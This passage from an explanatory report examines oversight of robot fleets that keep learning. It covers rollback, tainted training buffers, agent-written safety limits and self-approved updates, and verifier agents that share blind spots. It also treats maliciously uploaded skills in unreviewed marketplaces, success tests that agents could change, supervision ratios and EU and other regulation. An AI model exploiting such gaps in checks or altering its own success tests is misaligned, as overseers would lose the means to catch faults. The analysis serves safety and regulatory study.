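or 7% in a week and 26% in a month, however many robots at that site have the update. Trying it at several sites with different weather and customers would help more than adding robots at one.

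A small trial can also miss rare faults. The 12 school-bus citations came from about 3,000 cars over two months, or roughly one per 15,000 car-days. At that rate, a trial with 100 cars would have averaged one citation about every five months. Incidents without a citation could have revealed the fault sooner, but only if someone was looking for them.

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, is quick if the company has kept that version and the robots are online. It can remove a fault that a recent update introduced, as in the school-bus case, but it also removes any improvements in that update. It doesn't help when the earlier versions have the same fault. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered systems dating back to March 2022, so there may have been no sound version to return to. If someone deliberately uploads a harmful skill to a skill store, removing it from the store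 doesn't remove the copies already installed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the major community marketplaces for software agents' skills require no security review.

The operators of a fleet that keeps learning also need to clean up its data. If a faulty judge accepted thousands of boxes without cables, those episodes are still in the shared buffer after the robots return to the old policy. The next round of training will bring the fault back unless somebody removes or relabels them.

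## December 2026: what people still check and what the law requires

A company can roll back an update or clean up its training data only after somebody notices a fault. People who steer robots, judge their attempts and put the objects back have many chances to notice one. Whoever empties the phone box after each attempt, for example, will see that the cable is missing. In 2026 machines took over several of these jobs, but each system automated a different set:

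| Job | Collective Experience Learning | ENPIRE | ASPIRE | RHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | People, who also corrected the robots | People | None | None |
| Success labels | People | A program that agents wrote with human feedback | Checks that people wrote | A scoring program that people wrote |
| Resets | People | A program that agents wrote with human feedback | The simulator; people for the Rubik's Cube | The simulator |
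| Safety limits | People | Agents, with human feedback | People, through the basic functions | Simulation only |
| Choice of training method | People | Agents | People set the procedure; agents write the control programs | People set the procedure; agents write the control programs |
| Approval of a new version | Automatic during training; researchers test the final policy | Agents, guided by the frozen test | A second agent and a coordinating agent | The scoring program |

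In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people still judged and reset every episode, while ENPIRE automated both jobs. Xiao and colleagues say the human effort is needed only once, because all the robots then use the same success test, reset routine and safety limits. Agents also write the limits, and revise them after people assess them. If people miss a mistake at that stage, it reaches every station.

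In all four systems, new versions can take effect during training without a person's approval. By contrast, people review every draft skill in *HexaShell*.

These projects measured how often the robots succeeded, how long they took and what the AI models cost, but not how well oversight worked. Researchers could test oversight by planting faulty skills among sound ones and counting how many the checkers stopped. A high success rate doesn't show that oversight works, because robots may do well even if their checkers would miss every fault.

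### Reading what a robot has learned

People can check skills stored as text or code before any robot runs them, which they can't do with network weights. But *HexaShell* has 205 skills of about a page each. At five minutes a page, one person would need 17 hours to read them all, and more time whenever the agents revise them. Even ENPIRE's eight agents, which read much faster than people do, had trouble keeping up with one another's changes.

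Reviewers also find only some kinds of fault by reading. They can spot an excessive grip force or a missing step, but may miss a fault that arises only when two sound pieces of software interact, as in Waymo's school-bus case.

Engineers can put a readable limit around an unreadable policy. For grip force, this could be a single line of code:

force sent = min(force requested, 40 newtons).

If the network outputs a command for 60 newtons, the gripper receives 40. An engineer can check the line that sets this limit without understanding the network, and the line stays the same when the weights change. ENPIRE's limits on where the arm may go are a similar safeguard. But a force limit can't detect that the cable is missing, so it protects people and equipment better than it protects the quality of the work.

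### When one agent checks another

Suppose 10% of the skills proposed for ASPIRE's library are faulty, and a second agent, the verifier, catches 90% of the faulty ones. Then only 1% of the proposed skills would be both faulty and accepted.

That result depends on the two agents making different mistakes. If p is the share of faulty proposals, d is the share of ordinary faults that the verifier catches, and c is the share of faults that neither agent can recognise, the share that gets through is

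p · [c + (1 − c) · (1 − d)].

With c at 30%, 3.7% of the proposals are faulty skills that pass verification. A second verifier running the same AI model lowers this only to 3.1%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 3%.

A model from another company may make different mistakes, but this isn't guaranteed. In RLE-BENCH, all 11 AI systems made the same kind of mistake about a mobile base's stability. A physical test, which doesn't depend on a model's judgment, would have revealed the problem.

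The number of trials matters too. Suppose a skill works half the time and a verifier accepts it after one success in three tries. It would pass with probability

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

Such a check would show that the skill can work, but not that it works reliably. One agent checking another is therefore a useful filter for bad instructions, but skills that could hurt someone also need repeated physical trials and a success test that the agents can't change.

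### How many robots one person can supervise

*Fleet-DAgger* (2022), by Ryan Hoque, Ken Goldberg and colleagues, studies how to divide human attention among robots that share one policy and outnumber the people available to help them. At every step, a program ranks the robots by how much they need help and assigns people to those at the top. Those people take control for a while, and the policy learns from their corrections.

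The researchers measured return on human effort, which is roughly the robots' total reward divided by the amount of human help. They compared ways of ranking 100 simulated robots for human help. Their own method ranked robots by whether they had broken a constraint, how uncertain the policy was about its next action, and how likely they were to fail. It achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other methods. They also had two people remotely help four real arms push blocks. The results show that choosing which robots to help matters a great deal, but they don't establish how many robots one person can safely supervise.

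*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), by Huihan Liu and colleagues, describes a system that uses a network to predict the outcome of a robot's next actions. The system requests human help when that outcome looks abnormal, and it adjusts its criteria as the policy improves so that people get fewer requests.

A simple calculation shows how strongly the number depends on reliability. If a person can spend B minutes of each hour helping, each robot does k jobs an hour and fails in a share q of them, and each failure takes t minutes to fix, the person can support

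N = B / (k · q · t)

robots. Take B as 42 minutes, k as 24 jobs and t as 3 minutes. AgiBot's phone-packing policy failed 20.8% of the time before fleet learning and 1.7% afterwards. One person could support about 3 robots with the first policy and 34 with the second. AutoRT's supervisors, whose robots failed much more often, had three to five moving robots each.

The figure of 34 is correct only if every robot detects its own failures and calls for help. If the person has to look at each finished box for five seconds, that adds two minutes per robot every hour, and the figure drops to 13. Once robots rarely fail, checking their work can take more time than fixing their mistakes. Checking is also monotonous, because the person sees about 60 good boxes for every bad one.

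Correcting robots during training takes even closer attention, which may be why AgiBot's policies improved little or not at all when the number of robots being corrected grew from 8 to 16.

### Proving that failures are rare

A fleet can also share the work of testing. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n trials without a failure would be

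(1 − 0.0001)^n.

This falls below 5% at about 30,000 trials. At three minutes each, those trials take 1,500 robot-hours. That is about two months of nonstop work for one robot, or about 16 hours for 96 robots if people or machines reset the objects without delay.

If one trial fails, the company would need about 47,400 trials in total, or 25 hours with the same fleet. Even good robots will often fail at least once. A robot that fails once in 20,000 jobs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

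AgiBot's tests had a more modest purpose and used 120 trials for each policy and task. That is enough to show that one policy is much better than another, but far too few to show that serious failures are rare. Even 120 successes out of 120 would have shown with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2.5%.

The judge also has to be accurate. If a program judging the trials detects only half of all failures, 30,000 trials with no recorded failure show only that fewer than 1 in 5,000 jobs fail. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 fail would take 60,000 trials. If the judge can't detect a certain kind of failure, more trials won't reveal it.

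A 16-hour test in one building also covers only one day's conditions, so it has the same weakness as a short staged release.

Each update also changes the policy. If a company ran the full test on a new version every day, its 96 robots would spend about two-thirds of their time on tests. It makes more sense to keep the safety limits separate from the learned policy and test those limits thoroughly once, then give each new policy a shorter test. European law encourages a similar approach.

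### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. It sets safety requirements for most machines sold in the EU. It exempts ordinary cars and machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it may not cover some experimental robots.

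The strictest procedure applies to machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure a safety function, meaning one that protects against a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. This would include a network that detects people and stops the robot's arm, but not normally one that packs phones. If the system is built into a robot, the strictest procedure covers only that system.

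A notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU country for such checks, must assess it. The European Commission's draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), confirm that manufacturers cannot skip this step for products in that category.

The regulation also sets design requirements, and several of them matter for robots that learn:

| Subject | Requirement |
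|---|---|
| Learning | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while it learns |
| Range of action | A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space |
| Human intervention | People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe |
| Software versions | A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload |
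| Safety decisions | A self-evolving machine's safety software must record data on its decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data last one year |
| Other software changes | The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration |

The rule on correction requires that a person be able to intervene, but it doesn't require constant supervision. The rule on range of action could be difficult for manufacturers of general-purpose humanoids to meet. An arm that packs phones has an obvious defined task, but for a robot whose owner can download new skills from a store, the manufacturer would have to describe in advance a set of tasks wide enough to cover those skills and narrow enough for a meaningful risk assessment.

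The European Union requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a function that sends information and warnings to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see it and its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not operate when this function is off. The rule sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor. However, manufacturers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fairly describes watching dozens of reliable robots for a rare mistake.

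### The dispute over frozen networks

Most robot networks stop changing when training ends, and manufacturers install them with fixed weights. The law doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it's unclear whether the term covers these networks. While the law was still a proposal, Mattiuzzo, Vock and Mössner (2021) wrote in *Sichere Maschinen* that its conditions for AI needed to be checked to see whether they were complete, clear and verifiable.

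The Danish Technological Institute, in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, uses a broad working definition that includes any machine-learning software that works from generalisations drawn from data, whether it was trained before or during operation. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reaches the same conclusion, arguing that the unpredictability comes from learned behaviour itself, so fixing the weights doesn't remove it. Both organisations sell assessments or related services, so they benefit from a broad definition, but the argument has force because a frozen network can still fail to recognise a person in an unusual posture.

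The wording also supports a narrower reading. "Self-evolving" ordinarily describes something that keeps changing, and a frozen network doesn't change. Under the law's general principles, manufacturers are to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior during its life, which also fits systems that learn after sale. DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, likewise distinguishes systems that stop learning, and so always behave the same way, from those that keep learning in use. It says systems that keep learning must not have a dangerous effect on safety functions.

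The dispute may make little practical difference at first for devices that detect people, which appear on a second list in the law whatever technology they use. Their makers can assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has recognised as meeting its legal requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no such standards for AI exist yet under the machinery law. So a frozen network that detects people would probably need an outside assessment even under the narrow reading.

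The Commission is preparing a guide to the law, but the experts drafting it haven't agreed on the text about AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four other chapters came out provisionally in November 2026. The Commission's guide won't be binding. When the expert group discussed unclear rules on seat belts, member states pointed out that courts would follow the text of the law.

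### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect on July 27, 2026. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, by removing machinery from the part of the Act where the detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems apply directly. Without the amendment, the maker of a machine with such a system would have had to follow both those requirements and the Machinery Regulation.

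Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards recognised under the AI Act. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but notes that their effect depends on what the Commission writes.

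The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety function. A system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only improve performance, automate work or add convenience don't qualify. The change affects which machines will face the new requirements, but the Machinery Regulation's own definition still determines which learning systems need a notified body.

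The machinery law also applies in Northern Ireland. According to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from its Department for the Economy, the British government expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk for now. The government explains that a machine counts only if its AI is a safety component, which includes AI whose failure could endanger people, and the machine belongs to a category for which the law provides outside assessment.

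Those categories include chainsaws, presses and vehicle lifts, but none is specific to robots or humanoids. A humanoid with a learned walking policy could fall on someone, but that risk alone wouldn't put it in a listed category. It would still have to meet the general safety requirements, though its manufacturer could assess whether it does without outside help.

### How the law would treat a fleet update

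The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) states in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, that a manufacturer's original risk assessment should cover software updates the manufacturer already foresees. If AgiBot sold a phone-packing robot and planned regular improvements to the robot's policy, it would have to assess the risks of those improvements before the sale. An update within that plan wouldn't require a new assessment of the whole machine.

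An unplanned change to a machine is a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes a substantial modification has to assess the machine again.

Suppose a warehouse downloads an outside developer's skill that makes a mobile robot lift crates twice as heavy as the robot's maker planned for. If the robot now needs a heavier base to avoid tipping over, the change is probably substantial. The warehouse might then have to do the new assessment, even if it only clicked a button in an app to install the skill.

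Suppose an unplanned update makes an arm swing faster near people, but the existing guards are still sufficient. The update increases the risk but doesn't meet the definition. National authorities could still order a correction or a recall if they found the robot dangerous, even if it complied with the law, but they would usually have to learn about the danger first.

Under the EU's usual type-examination procedure, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change to a learned safety system, such as a person detector, that could affect compliance, and the body has to approve it. Retraining the detector every night would be hard under that procedure. A company can avoid the problem by keeping the detector fixed and letting only the packing policy learn from the fleet.

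### Rules in the United States and China

American rules for medical devices deal with planned software changes more directly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan can then make those changes without a new application.

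The EU also lets a machine maker plan updates in advance, but for most robots the maker assesses that plan itself. Under an FDA-style system, a regulator would first agree to what may change and what test each version must pass. A plan for a packing robot might allow new weights for the same task after 1,000 trials without a dangerous movement on robots not used in training. That would show, with 95% confidence, that dangerous movements occur in less than about 0.3% of trials. The FDA's system covers medical devices, such as surgical robots, but not warehouse robots.

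The main American rule for robots at work is much more general. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Industry groups also publish voluntary standards, including one for industrial robots that they revised in 2025.

Industry organisations in Shanghai published governance guidelines for humanoids in July 2024. Under the guidelines, makers should ensure that humanoids don't threaten human safety, and should set up risk warnings and emergency procedures. In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for future humanoid standards, which covers safety and ethics. Neither document sets a binding procedure for approving learned updates.

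Cutting the power usually makes an ordinary robot arm safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over, a problem that older rules for robot arms didn't have to solve. The European Union normally requires a stopped machine to cut power to its motors, but allows a monitored stop with the power on where operation requires it. In 2025 an international group began writing a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively.
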